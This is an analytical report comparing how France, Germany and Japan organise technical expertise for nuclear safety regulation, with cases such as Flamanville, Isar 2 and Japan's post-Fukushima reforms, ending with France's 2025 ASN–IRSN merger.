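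According to ASN's *Stress corrosion* (2022), the authority required EDF on 7 November to repair two welds before restarting the reactor, because their cracks appeared to be up to 4.7 and 6.1 millimetres deep. ASN and IRSN therefore agreed, against EDF's wishes. ASN might well have made the same decision with its own experts, but IRSN had at least raised a clear technical objection when there was strong pressure to keep reactors running.

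They differed more on the causes. OPECST's *Audition publique sur les problèmes de corrosion sous contrainte* (2022) records a parliamentary hearing on 27 October at which ASN's president, like EDF, named the shape of the pipes and the stresses in them as the main factors. IRSN's director general, Jean-Christophe Niel, accepted that temperature differences within the pipes were the origin, but also pressed EDF to investigate oxygen. Water from storage tanks carried oxygen into the cooling circuit, and IRSN thought this could make cracking more likely and speed it up. EDF's measurements showed little oxygen at the reactor outlet, so Niel wanted EDF to look upstream of the core, at the water coming from the tanks. If IRSN was right, replacing pipes with identical ones would leave part of the cause in place.

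Niel also said that IRSN's own calculations of a break in two injection pipes at once confirmed EDF's conclusion that the core of a 1,300-megawatt reactor would not melt. About ten people at IRSN worked on stress corrosion, the equivalent of five full-time posts. A separate institute may still have too few people free when an unexpected problem arises. At the same hearing, Yves Marignac, a nuclear specialist at the négaWatt institute and a frequent critic of EDF, praised the speed and scope of the technical work but regretted that IRSN had been less critical in this case than in others.

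### The Flamanville vessel

The separation was much weaker in the earlier case of the reactor vessel at Flamanville in Normandy, where EDF was building an EPR, a large pressurized-water reactor. Areva NP, the manufacturer, had forged the domed lid and bottom of the steel vessel from unusually large ingots. Carbon concentrates in parts of an ingot as it cools, and the forge had not removed enough of those parts. According to IRSN's *Note relative à l’examen de l’aptitude au service* (2017), tests in late 2014 found carbon contents of up to 0.32 per cent, against an expected maximum of 0.22. The extra carbon reduced the steel's toughness, which is its ability to stop an existing crack from spreading. This mattered because the safety case for such a reactor assumes that the vessel will never break.

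A vessel can fracture suddenly if a harmful flaw, steel that is not tough enough and a heavy load from pressure or a temperature change coincide. Areva NP inspected the two domes for flaws and calculated the worst loads. To measure the toughness, it cut samples from three similar domes intended for EPRs in Britain and the United States, because cutting samples from the real domes would have ruined them. The tests showed that the carbon had raised the temperature at which the steel changes from brittle to ductile by about ten to a few tens of degrees. In December 2016, Areva NP concluded that both domes were fit for service and needed no special inspections once the reactor was running.

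ASN's pressure equipment department reviewed the file with IRSN, and directors from both bodies signed a joint report, *Analyse des conséquences de l’anomalie des calottes de la cuve* (2017). IRSN's own fracture calculations did not contradict the manufacturer's. The reviewers accepted that the steel was tough enough, with margins smaller than for sound steel but still above the design criteria. They did not accept that inspections were unnecessary, because the manufacturing fault had weakened the first line of defence. EDF would have to check regularly that no flaws had appeared. This looked feasible for the bottom but harder for the lid, which has many openings for control rods and instruments. IRSN advised replacing the lid within a few years if EDF could not find a way to inspect it.

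The standing group for pressure equipment met on 26 and 27 June 2017 and largely agreed. Its opinion, ASN's *Avis relatif aux conséquences de l’anomalie de concentration en carbone des calottes* (2017), includes a dissent by two members, one of them Marignac. They argued that inspections would only check for the feared damage and would not restore the lost safety margin. They wrote that even if the steel was strong enough, the vessel fell short of a satisfactory level of safety, and that replacing both domes before start-up still seemed technically possible.

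ASN gave its own opinion in October, after a public consultation. In *Avis n° 2017-AV-0298* (2017), it accepted the vessel on condition that EDF inspect the bottom at each full requalification of the cooling circuit and stop using the lid after 31 December 2024, by which time ASN expected a replacement to be available. A 2018 draft authorization, quoted in Global Chance's objection to it (2018), contained the same date.

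ASN set a deadline where IRSN had said a "few years", but otherwise the two hardly differed. They had written the assessment together, so the public had no separate IRSN review to check ASN's against. The clearest disagreement in the published papers came from two members of an advisory group. This supports recording dissent, which a regulator can do under any of the four arrangements.

### Publishing before the authority decides

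From 2016, IRSN's opinions normally appeared on ASN's website 15 to 30 days after delivery. ASN and IRSN could agree to delay publishing a sensitive opinion, for instance to announce it together. Opinions on national defence stayed secret. The timetable did not depend on ASN's decision, so an opinion could become public while the case was still open.

PNC-France, an association that campaigns for nuclear power, objected strongly to IRSN publishing its opinions before ASN had decided. It argued that IRSN should give its opinions to ASN alone, because ASN also has to hear the standing groups and the operator before it decides, free of outside pressure. Publishing one expert view partway through, it said, deprived ASN of control over part of the process and weakened ASN's position. The association also argued that IRSN usually examined one technical point, whereas ASN had to consider the safety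 of the whole plant. For example, additional equipment might make a reactor slightly safer on paper but also make it more complicated to run and increase the risk of human error.

The association is right that a narrow opinion can mislead readers who take it for an assessment of the whole plant, but ASN could address this by explaining what else it had considered. The claim that publication also broke the 2006 law on nuclear transparency is hard to defend, because the French environment code made informing the public one of IRSN's tasks, and Dufour and Rome count publishing its opinions as part of that task.

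IRSN defended openness as part of its job and described access to its expertise as a way for citizens to take part in the debate. For the Flamanville vessel, it held three public discussions between December 2015 and September 2016, before Areva NP had submitted its final file. ASN was a partner in these meetings, along with the local information committee and the national association of such committees. At least in that case, ASN evidently did not think that discussing a review before it was finished would weaken it.

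The Cattenom case strengthens the objection. Eleven days before ASN announced its decision, Niel told the parliamentary hearing that the case for running with a crack needed strengthening. To let EDF postpone the repairs, ASN would then have had to overrule its own expert institute in front of Parliament and the press. That would have been uncomfortable, but ASN would still have been free to do it, and the public would have been entitled to an explanation.

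## Standing expert companies: Germany's GRS and TÜV organizations

Germany divides both regulation and technical support among several organizations, whereas France had one authority and one institute. Ministries of the federal states license and supervise nuclear plants, and the federal environment ministry (BMUKN) oversees the state ministries. The states get most of their technical advice from the TÜV organizations, which are private inspection companies. The federal ministry's main adviser is GRS, a non-profit company that the TÜVs partly own. Germany's last power reactors closed in April 2023, but the ministries still use these advisers as they supervise the dismantling.

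### State ministries and section 20

The German constitution allows the states to carry out nuclear law on behalf of the federation. In Bavaria, for example, the state environment ministry examines applications for the Isar 2 plant, grants licences, inspects the site and can order a shutdown. According to *Functions*, a page on the government's nuclear safety portal, the federation checks that the states act lawfully and expediently, and may give them binding instructions. BMUKN, the federal environment ministry, describes such instructions in its *Report by the Government of the Federal Republic of Germany* (2025) as a last resort for when talks fail. The federation then decides the substance, but the state must still issue the decision, even if its minister opposes it, because only the state may deal with the operator.

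Section 20 of the Atomic Energy Act lets the authorities call in experts when licensing or supervising a plant. These experts may enter the plant at any time, carry out the checks they need and demand information from the staff. They cannot give the operator orders, but their contracts oblige them to report at once anything that calls for official action.

In the pipe-break example, a TÜV would carry out the confirmatory analysis for the state ministry. The ministry would define the scope of the review, but the TÜV's engineers would not have to follow technical instructions, and the ministry would not have to accept their conclusion.

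The federal ministry, BMUKN, estimates that licensing and supervising a single plant takes 30 to 40 people a year, counting officials and outside experts. Its whole directorate for nuclear safety has about 40. A state with two or three reactors needs specialists in welding, control electronics, earthquakes and fire protection, but could hardly keep each of them busy all year. A TÜV can share them among several plants, and it owns test equipment that a ministry would seldom use. The TÜVs also had long experience of this kind of work, because they began in the nineteenth century as associations that inspected their members' steam boilers.

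Most of the state ministries have long-term framework agreements with a TÜV, which must keep enough qualified staff for the work. Officials visited each plant about once a week on average, and more often during refuelling, while TÜV inspectors were there almost permanently.

### GRS, the TÜVs and the Reactor Safety Commission

The federation, the states and the TÜVs agreed to create GRS on 26 May 1976, according to GRS's *The first 40 years*. They merged a research laboratory for reactor control and plant safety with an institute of the TÜVs that wrote expert opinions. GRS started work in January 1977 with about 400 employees, 300 of them technical and scientific experts.

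The German federal government owns 46.15 per cent of GRS, the TÜVs together own another 46.15 per cent, and Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia own 3.85 per cent each, according to BMUKN's *Global Research for Safety*. GRS names the federal environment and research ministries and the federal offices for nuclear waste and radiation protection as its main customers or funders. They pay mostly for particular research projects and expert opinions, so GRS depends on a steady flow of federal orders, whereas IRSN received a large annual grant.

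GRS does very little work for the state authorities, according to *Authorised experts*, another page on the government portal. It deals mainly with questions that affect many plants. It develops computer codes, studies accidents and evaluates faults reported in Germany and abroad. Since 1981 it has also sent authorities, experts and operators information notices on such faults, about 400 by the end of 2016. If a type of valve fails at one plant, for example, GRS can warn the others, and the TÜV at each site can check the valves there.

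The Reactor Safety Commission (RSK) advises the federal ministry on broader questions and publishes its recommendations. Its unpaid members come mainly from universities, research institutes, expert organizations and industry. The roles of the commission, GRS and the TÜV organizations overlap somewhat. GRS ran the commission's secretariat in its early years, and in the 1980s it joined the Bavarian TÜV and a radiation research centre to assess a reprocessing plant planned at Wackersdorf.

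### The German Risk Study

In 1977 the federal research ministry commissioned GRS to estimate the risk that nuclear plants posed to the population. GRS took its method from the Rasmussen report, a 1975 American study, and so introduced probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to Germany. PRA estimates how often accident sequences occur and how much harm each would do.

As a simplified example of the first part, suppose a cooling pipe leaks once in 500 years of operation, and either of two emergency pumps can replace the lost water. If each pump fails once in 100 attempts and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. A leak without a working pump would then occur once in 5 million years (500 × 10,000).

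But the pumps may share a weakness, such as a faulty lubricant. If this disables both once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of losing both rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0011. The accident becomes eleven times as frequent, or about once in 450,000 years. Analysts repeat this calculation for many accident sequences, then estimate how much radioactive material each would release and whom it would harm. The results depend heavily on how they judge rare shared faults, for which they have little data.

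Research minister Volker Hauff presented the German Risk Study on 14 August 1979, less than five months after the accident at Three Mile Island. By then GRS had begun to analyse the accident, and it later recommended safety improvements for German plants. In 1989 it completed a second phase of the risk study, using better methods and newer research.

In 1982 the research ministry asked GRS for a similar analysis of the SNR-300, a sodium-cooled fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar. GRS concluded that, within the accuracy of the analysis, the SNR-300's risk matched that of a pressurized-water reactor. The finding supported a project the ministry was backing, but the reactor never started up, and the ministry abandoned it in 1991.

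### Plant knowledge at the operator's expense

TÜV inspectors can follow the same plant for many years. They may remember an earlier repair to a pipe, or notice that the operator's description of a pump does not match the installed pump. A US laboratory working on a single task order has less chance to learn such things, and an official who visits once a week would probably miss many of them too.

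The TÜVs can also recruit specialists outside the civil service, and their engineers do not have to defend the licensing decision in a state parliament. IRSN's former experts share this advantage, but a TÜV has other income if one ministry stops using it.

The state ministry chooses and pays the TÜV, then recovers the fees from the operator if they are reasonable for the work. BMUKN argues that this prevents the operator from influencing the assessment. State parliaments still set the ministries' budgets for experts, but cutting them would save taxpayers little because the operator reimburses the fees. The federal ministry cannot recover its costs from operators this way. It receives about €65 million a year from the federal budget for research, studies, advisory commissions and related work, so GRS remains more exposed than the TÜV to political decisions about funding.

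### Ties to industry and to government

The TÜVs also sell testing and certification to industrial companies, including the energy industry, which gives them a reason to avoid a reputation for being difficult. The TÜVs' contracts with the ministries require the experts to be impartial and independent of the operators' economic interests, and the ministry knows who writes each opinion. These safeguards help with individual assessments, but they do not remove the company's wider interest in good relations with industry.

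Another difficulty is that the TÜVs are part-owners of GRS, which the federal ministry may ask to check a TÜV finding it doubts. However, public shareholders hold a majority and GRS is a non-profit company, so the TÜVs have little financial reason to interfere.

The stronger pressure on GRS probably comes from the federal government. It is GRS's joint largest shareholder and main source of work, and according to GRS, a parliamentary state secretary from the federal environment ministry chairs the supervisory board. In a statement to the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, the lawyer Ulrich Wollenteit accused politicians of concealing extremely worrying results from a GRS study. He wrote that even the summary became public only through a leak. If he is right, GRS produced an unwelcome finding but lacked IRSN's usual ability to make sure the public heard about it.

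Ministries may also come to depend on a TÜV that knows the plant better than they do. According to BMUKN, officials who use outside experts mainly need broad, general knowledge, so that they can check whether an opinion covers every relevant area and decide between conflicting opinions. Such knowledge may not be enough to notice that a calculation treats old fuel pellets like new ones. Some states have appointed technical coordinators with specialist knowledge, and ministries can ask another organization for a second opinion. But an official has to suspect a problem before asking for a second opinion, and a replacement for the TÜV would need years to learn the plant.

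### Counter-experts

German licensing law lets the public challenge an application. For major projects, the authority displays the documents for two months, collects objections and holds a hearing on them with the applicant and the objectors. It must give reasons for its decision, which can be challenged in court. But residents could use all these rights and still lack the expertise to dispute a TÜV calculation. Opponents of nuclear power needed their own scientists, and some came from the Öko-Institut, a research institute that grew out of the anti-nuclear movement of the 1970s.

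The authorities later began to hire critics such as the Öko-Institut. BMUKN now lists the institute among its expert organizations, along with GRS and two smaller firms, and state ministries consult it on special issues. This gives officials a second opinion from people with a different background. It also partly addresses the complaint about dependence on the TÜVs, although the ministry still decides when to consult the institute and on what.

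The 2022 dispute over Isar 2 shows what a second opinion can add. Gas was short after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and politicians were debating whether to keep the last three reactors running past their legal closing date of 31 December. On 3 March, the nuclear safety directorate of the federal environment ministry (then BMUV) concluded in *Laufzeitverlängerungen deutscher Atomkraftwerke* (2022) that an extension was not justifiable on safety grounds.

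TÜV SÜD reached almost the opposite conclusion about Isar 2. It found that the plant met the safety and security rules and that nothing prevented it from running beyond 2022. Any measures it recommended could wait until the plant was back in normal operation or be carried out during it, without a special shutdown. The federal ministry's reply, *Gewährleistung der Versorgungssicherheit im Bereich Elektrizität* (2022), records that Bavaria sent it this statement in May with a legal opinion by the lawyer Christian Raetzke. The ministry was not persuaded. In a note of 11 June, BMUV (2022) explained that an extension would do little for the energy supply, so the safety problems had been decisive.

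The two sides were partly answering different questions, since TÜV SÜD had checked compliance with the rules, while the ministry had weighed safety concerns against the benefit of more electricity. A plant could also comply without a recent full review, because the Atomic Energy Act excused operators from the ten-yearly safety review if they committed to closing the plant within three years of the review's due date.

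Each conclusion also suited the government that relied on it. Bavaria wanted the reactors to keep running, while a Green politician headed the federal ministry. TÜV SÜD could expect more inspection work from an operating plant, although dismantling also requires experts. These interests don't prove that either assessment was wrong, but they gave outsiders good reason to want another one.

The environmental organization BUND commissioned the physicist Oda Becker to write *Risiken einer Laufzeitverlängerung* (Becker 2022), which comments on TÜV SÜD's assessment. Becker could review the assessment because it was public, but she also had a client with a cause, and the Atomic Energy Act gave her no right to enter the plant and check for herself. Counter-experts can look for weak arguments in an official opinion, but they can seldom collect new evidence about the plant.

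The Bundestag's *Protokoll der 24. Sitzung* (2022) lists Raetzke, Christoph Pistner of the Öko-Institut and Heinz Smital of Greenpeace among those present at the environment committee's hearing on 9 November, before parliament voted on the government's bill. The bill, which the lawyer Dörte Fouquet assessed for the committee, allowed all three reactors to run until 15 April 2023. Parliament passed it, and the reactors closed on that date.

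### Keeping the expertise after the last reactors

Experts are still needed after a reactor closes, because the state ministries have to supervise the dismantling, the handling of waste and the clearance of material clean enough to leave regulatory control. Core-melt accidents matter less once the fuel has been removed. Section 20 experts also work on waste repositories. In 2019, for example, the federal waste office advertised in TED, the European Union's register of public tenders, for an expert to advise it on supervising the Morsleben repository.

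GRS has 355 employees, about as many as in 2015, and receives orders worth about €50 million a year. Its customers include the European Commission and foreign nuclear regulators. It issued 69 research reports in 2025, and 255 institutions in more than 40 countries use its simulation codes. It has also moved into newer fields, and Bayern Innovativ's *Competencies Fusion technologies* lists it as part of Bavaria's fusion network.

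The federal government adopted a strategy to preserve nuclear expertise in August 2020, more than two years before the last reactors closed. It funds doctoral posts and junior research groups, and in 2023 the environment ministry set up two training networks, one for nuclear safety and waste disposal and one for radiation protection. Authorities interview colleagues about to retire, and share more than 130,000 documents with expert organizations through an online portal.

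According to BMUKN, many experienced officials have retired or soon will, and the authorities can often replace them only with people who have no relevant nuclear knowledge. New staff need about three years of training. GRS can keep its codes in use by working on foreign reactors, but the TÜV inspectors gained much of their knowledge from almost daily work in operating German plants, an opportunity their successors will not have.

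## Moving the experts into the regulator: Japan after Fukushima

When the Fukushima Daiichi plant lost its cooling in March 2011, Japan's regulator relied on a separate expert organization, as France's did. After the accident, Japan first took nuclear regulation away from the ministry that promoted nuclear power. About eighteen months later, in 2014, it abolished the expert organization and moved its staff into a new regulator. The two reforms dealt with different problems, though people often discuss them as one.

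### NISA, JNES and their ministry

Until 2012, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated Japan's nuclear plants. World Nuclear News' *More manpower for Japanese regulator* (2014) describes NISA as part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promoted nuclear energy. NISA's officials were ministry officials, who could move between regulating the industry and promoting it during an ordinary career. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission advised the government and checked NISA's licensing reviews.

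The Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES) did much of the technical work. Japan set it up in 2003 to inspect nuclear installations and carry out safety analyses, according to World Nuclear News' *Extra experts for Japanese regulator*, and it had about 400 staff. In the pipe-break example, JNES would have run the second code, NISA would have judged the result, and the minister responsible for energy supply would have granted the licence. METI also supervised JNES, so the experts worked outside the regulator but under the same ministry.

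JNES also depended on the companies it was inspecting more than its role suggested. After the accident, it emerged that its inspectors had relied on inspection documents those companies had drafted. An inspector who works from such a document tends to check what the company chose to include, and may never look at a weld the company left out.

### What the parliamentary commission found

Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC), which reported in July 2012 after interviewing more than a thousand people. The commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the company that ran the plant. It called this relationship regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it should control.

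Part of NAIIC's evidence was that regulators would ask the operators what they wanted before introducing a new requirement. In one case, the regulators had told operators that they need not plan for a long loss of all alternating-current power, because this was unlikely and other safeguards existed. They then asked the operators to write the justification for leaving it out. The commission had to use its legal power to demand documents before it could prove this. A long loss of power stopped the cooling at Fukushima.

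NAIIC also concluded that NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. They also knew that a tsunami higher than the design assumed could disable the seawater pumps and damage the core. NISA knew that TEPCO had taken no measures against this, but gave it no specific instructions. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, where the ground around the first four reactors was 10 metres above sea level. It gave NISA that figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the accident.

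The companies therefore held much of the detailed knowledge and could decide when to share it. According to NAIIC, the regulators' lack of expertise led to regulatory capture and delayed new rules. This is a good argument for strengthening a regulator's technical staff, but the tsunami evidence only partly supports it. NISA lacked the 2008 figure but had understood the basic danger for five years. More engineers might have helped it challenge TEPCO's assumptions, but the ministry wanted the plants running, and engineers could not have made it order expensive work on them.

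### A new regulator, then its experts

The Diet passed the law creating the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) in June 2012. Under Article 1, the law's purpose is to end the harm done by "vertically-divided administration" (translation by the Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2012), meaning ministries that each ran their own part of nuclear policy. The NRA began work in September. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners, including the chairman, with the Diet's consent. Its status is similar to a ministry's, and it submits its budget to the Ministry of Finance. The authorities that promote nuclear energy have no part in approving that budget, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016).

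The 2012 law had also required the government to abolish JNES and bring its staff into the NRA, but this needed further legislation, which the Diet passed in November 2013 and which took effect on 1 March 2014. Two days later, the NRA held a ceremony for the 384 people who had joined from JNES. The Japan Times' *NRA adds 384 staff from defunct agency* (2014) put the enlarged staff at around 1,000, so more than a third came from JNES. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the former JNES staff would inspect plants and analyse their design and safety. This was much the same work as before.

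The transferred experts' legal position changed more than their duties. JNES was a public agency whose employees were not civil servants, whereas the NRA's staff are. The experts therefore came under the government's rules on pay, grades and promotion. This gave them a more secure position within the state, but made it harder for the NRA to match the salaries that electricity companies could offer scarce specialists such as seismologists.

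For almost a year and a half, Japan had an independent regulator with an outside expert organization. The table shows the sequence.

| Period | Regulator | Where its main experts worked | Did METI control the regulator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 to September 2012 | NISA | JNES, under METI's supervision | Yes |
| September 2012 to February 2014 | NRA | JNES, in support of the NRA | No |
| From March 2014 | NRA | The NRA's own research department | No |

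### Why absorb them?

Under the old arrangement, a NISA official could receive a sound calculation from JNES but be unable to question it or explain it to an applicant. If the decision turned out badly, NISA could point to JNES's analysis, and JNES could reply that it had only answered NISA's question. Absorbing JNES into the regulator removes this excuse, because the same commission has to answer for both the calculation and the licence.

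Having the experts inside the regulator should also improve its decisions. Suppose the applicant in the pipe-break example offers to cap the power of the hottest fuel rods. An official can ask an in-house analyst the same afternoon how much the cap would lower the temperature and which assumption most affects the answer. With an outside organization, the official may have to write a new request, and has to know enough to ask the right question. Over time, officials who work closely with analysts should learn which results to distrust.

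The NRA's chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, had "high expectations" of the engineers and said Japan had learned from the accident how much regulators needed expertise. The IAEA also treats staff competence as one of the conditions of real independence. A regulator that cannot judge a company's analysis has to trust the company or someone else.

Absorbing the experts into the regulator also removes the chance for them to disagree with it openly, which IRSN's published opinions offered. Japan had less to lose than France, because METI supervised JNES, which never had IRSN's standing with the public.

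### How the experts worked inside the NRA

The best evidence on the early years comes from an IAEA mission to Tokyo in January 2016, almost two years after the merger. Nineteen senior regulatory experts from 17 countries compared Japan's system with the IAEA's standards, drawing partly on the NRA's assessment of its own weaknesses. Their criticisms are fairly reliable, since the NRA had admitted several of them itself. Their praise needs a little more caution because Japan had invited the mission.

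By then, operators had to show that their existing reactors met new safety rules before restarting them, and the NRA was short of people to check the applications. About 100 staff in its regulation department reviewed them, with help from another 100 specialists in the research department, most of whom had come from JNES. Two teams dealt with earthquakes and tsunamis. Four more teams covered the rest of the safety case, three for pressurized-water reactors and one for boiling-water reactors. Each of these four had 15 to 20 members, divided into groups for subjects such as fire, severe accidents, structures and operating procedures.

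Reviewers met the applicants almost daily and published summaries of the meetings. They took the main unresolved points to public sessions, which a commissioner chaired and the NRA broadcast online. The applicant then revised its submission. Finally, the reviewers wrote an assessment for the commissioners to endorse. The assessment for the first two reactors to pass, at Sendai in southern Japan, ran to about 400 pages. The NRA also had its own computer codes and could run independent calculations, for example of how a plant would respond to a sudden disturbance. It used no outside support organization for licensing power plants.

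This largely fits the case for absorption. The former JNES specialists were central to the NRA's most important work, and the commissioners had to defend the results in public. But the merger did not always put experts and decision-makers in the same teams, so some of the old boundary between NISA and JNES remained inside the NRA. The former JNES staff mostly worked in a separate department, which gave its expertise when the regulation department asked for it. The IAEA team found that departments and divisions tended to work in isolation, and that the review teams relied heavily on senior managers to pass information between them.

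The public sessions showed what the NRA asked of applicants, but might not have revealed a dispute among its own experts. The NRA had only an informal process for handling differing views. The informality mattered more after the merger, because a specialist who disagreed with the regulation department no longer had a separate organization to record the objection.

### Too few people

Absorbing JNES also did not give the NRA enough qualified staff. In 2016 it had 920 full-time and 330 part-time employees, and had concluded in its self-assessment that this was too few for its duties. It needed more specialists in severe accidents and extreme natural events, the subjects Fukushima had made urgent. It had not yet written down what reviewers had to know to qualify, and had prepared them for the new safety rules with a single lecture. Most of its guides on design-basis accidents, which a plant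 must be built to withstand, were old because the staff who could have revised them were busy with restart applications.

Japanese ministries rotate their general managers to new posts every two or three years to give them broad experience and keep them from settling into one position. In a technical regulator, managers may therefore leave just as they begin to understand the subject. The NRA reduced this problem by keeping most of these moves within the agency and applying the rule less strictly to researchers and inspectors. Even so, 7 per cent of its technical staff left in 2015, which the IAEA team considered high. At that rate, about three in ten would leave within five years (1 − 0.93⁵ ≈ 0.30), and their replacements would need time to learn the work.

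The IAEA team suggested better pay and benefits, more responsibility and a clear route to senior posts. An outside organization might have found some of these easier to provide, because it can set its own salaries and let specialists build careers on their expertise. But specialists inside the regulator can hope to shape its rules and decisions, which may matter to them as much as money.

### Inspections and the 2020 review

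The mission also called for changes to the law so that the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) could inspect plants more effectively. The NRA said the final report contained 13 recommendations and 13 suggestions. Within days of receiving it, the NRA announced that it would revise the law, nearly double its inspection staff and send some inspectors to the United States for training (Insurance Journal, *Japan Aims to Beef up Nuke Safety Check Competency After Bad Review*, 2016).

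The NRA left inspections before start-up for some users of radioactive sources to registered private bodies. These bodies issued the certificate directly to the user, and the NRA might not receive their report until the following month. The IAEA team thought the NRA supervised them too little to be confident in their work, a finding that recalled the old weakness of JNES. The cases involved radiation sources, not power reactors, but they show that the NRA still relied on outside organizations after bringing JNES in house.

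A smaller mission returned for eight days in January 2020, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to Japan* (2020). The IAEA said the team found that Japan had strengthened inspections and made significant progress, but wanted more done on radiation protection for workers and on transport safety. The improvement came from new powers, people and training, at least two years after the merger. Former JNES inspectors probably helped, but moving them into the NRA had not been enough.

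A recent case at the Hamaoka plant, on the coast south-west of Tokyo, shows a different limit of moving experts into the regulator. In December 2025 the plant's operator, Chubu Electric Power, admitted misconduct involving earthquake data it had submitted for the NRA's reactor review. In January 2026 it announced that it might have underestimated the risk. The NRA then began inspecting the company's headquarters, according to The Star's *Japan’s nuclear watchdog starts probe of plant operator’s HQ over data fraud* (2026). Experts who repeat a company's calculation using falsified data will get the same wrong answer. Wherever they are employed, they need access to the original records or their own measurements to detect the falsification.

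### The Japan Atomic Energy Agency

The NRA still uses outside experts for research. Its main external support organization for reactor safety is the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), a large public research body. JAEA's nuclear safety research centre studies, for example, how radiation makes reactor vessels brittle and how to keep the melted fuel at Fukushima from restarting a chain reaction. In 2016 the NRA planned to give this research more money and to send more of its staff to work at the centre, where they could develop skills they might not learn by reviewing applications.

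JAEA comes under the education and science ministry, which promotes nuclear research, and it also runs reactors and other facilities that the NRA regulates. The IAEA team recorded this as a possible conflict of interest. To address it, JAEA had separated its safety research from its regulated activities and set up a committee to oversee the arrangement. JAEA is also partly under the NRA's jurisdiction, according to an organization chart in *Overview of Nuclear Regulatory Inspection Program* (Kasagawa, 2024).

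The NRA has been strict with its adviser, JAEA. After repeated safety violations at Monju, an experimental fast reactor that JAEA operated, the NRA recommended that the science ministry find another operator. In December 2016 the minister reported that Monju would be decommissioned instead. A regulator can therefore have an outside research partner and still be firm, at least when it does not need that partner to review licence applications.

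### What each reform achieved

Most of the gain in independence came from the 2012 reform, which took the regulator out of METI, gave it commissioners not chosen by the ministries that promoted nuclear power, and kept those ministries out of its budget. At the end of the 2016 mission, the IAEA announced that the NRA had demonstrated independence and transparency but still had to strengthen its technical competence. The merger was meant to solve the competence problem, but after it the NRA was still doing better on independence.

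The timing of the new safety rules also suggests that an independent regulator could make use of separate experts. The NRA introduced the rules in 2013, while JNES was still supporting it as a separate organization. The rules required stronger protection against earthquakes and tsunamis and better preparation for severe accidents, and the law now let the NRA apply them to existing plants. The IAEA team praised Japan for doing this quickly.

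The merger most clearly helped the NRA by adding capacity for the restart reviews. It gave the NRA direct control over about 100 specialists who supported the reviews, and made it answerable for their analysis. JNES might have provided the same people under an agreement, as it had begun to do, but the NRA would have had to share control of their time and careers with JNES's managers. It is hard to say how much the merger improved the reviews, because the NRA was still changing its rules, training and inspections, and the two organizations did not operate separately for long enough to allow a comparison.

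## The French merger of 2025 and the dispute over it

On 1 January 2025, almost eleven years after a similar merger in Japan, France merged its nuclear regulator, ASN, with most of its expert institute, IRSN, to form the Authority for Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection (ASNR). ASN had made the decisions, and IRSN had assessed the technical files. Japan had acted after a nuclear accident and a damning parliamentary inquiry, but nothing comparable had happened in France. The French government was planning new reactors and wanted a single authority to deal with them. Opponents said the existing system worked and saw no reason to break it up.

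The government announced the plan in February 2023 and tried to add it to a nuclear bill that Parliament was already debating. The National Assembly rejected it that spring, and the government dropped it. According to the parliamentary television channel Public Sénat, a fight over pension reform had made Parliament tense, so the vote may not have been about nuclear safety alone.

A July 2023 report by OPECST, the joint parliamentary office that examines scientific questions, revived the idea. The government then drafted a separate bill. A Senate committee adopted it with substantial changes on 31 January 2024, according to the Senate's *Adapter la sûreté nucléaire aux enjeux de notre décennie* (2024), and the full Senate adopted it on 13 February. The National Assembly was more divided. On 12 March, deputies voted to restore Article 1, which gave the new authority its expert and research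 tasks and had been dropped from the text. The vote was 62 per cent in favour and 35 per cent against, with 330 deputies taking part, according to the vote-tracking website Datan (2024). Both chambers passed the final text on 9 April, and it became law on 21 May.

Maxime Laisney, a deputy of the left-wing party La France insoumise, later obtained the report that had led the President to choose a merger. He said it showed that the President wanted control over civil nuclear decisions, and that there was a wish to accommodate operators who wanted slightly looser safety rules. This is an opponent's interpretation. Deputies had to vote on the bill without seeing the report.

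### What went to the CEA and the armed forces

ASNR did not inherit all of IRSN. The merger law, *Loi n° 2024-450 du 21/05/24 relative à l'organisation de la gouvernance* (Journal officiel, 2024), gave the Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) or one of its subsidiaries the business of supplying and reading dosimeters, the badges that record workers' radiation doses. If the CEA sells that subsidiary, it must make sure the state or another public body owns all of it.

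IRSN's defence experts, who advised the state on the safety of military nuclear sites, the security of nuclear materials, non-proliferation and the ban on chemical weapons, also left. Under the law they became CEA employees on loan to the defence minister for three years, and they can insist on renewing the loan. A decree of 3 January 2025, listed in ASNR's *Les actualités réglementaires* (2026), transferred the work of their directorate.

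These transfers partly reversed the 2002 separation of the experts from the CEA. The CEA operates nuclear sites whose security these experts may have to assess, which is presumably why the law placed them with the ministry and made the CEA only their formal employer.

Jean-Christophe Niel, IRSN's last director general, said at a hearing on 7 November 2024 that 1,600 of the institute's roughly 1,800 employees would join ASN's 500 civil servants (OPECST, *Audition conjointe de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN) et de l'Institut*, 2024). That left roughly 200 people for the other two destinations.

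### Arguments for a single authority

Supporters of the merger pointed out that some specialists are too few to divide between organizations. Pierre-Marie Abadie, ASNR's president, gave the example of experts in human and organizational factors, who study how things like staffing and procedures affect safety. Two separate bodies would each need several, and both might have too few to deal with an unexpected problem. A merged authority can move them to the most urgent case. Merging does not add specialists, however, and Japan's regulator was still short of them two years after its own merger.

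The government also expected faster reviews. The law's full title refers to "the challenge" of reviving the nuclear industry, and HCTISN (2023), the official committee on nuclear transparency, noted that the bill was meant to make procedures more efficient. Within one authority, an official and an expert can agree on the scope of a question without negotiations between two institutions. But a formal handover also protects the expert from an official who wants a different answer. ASNR has kept such handovers in its rules, although stricter separation of the two roles reduces the time the merger can save.

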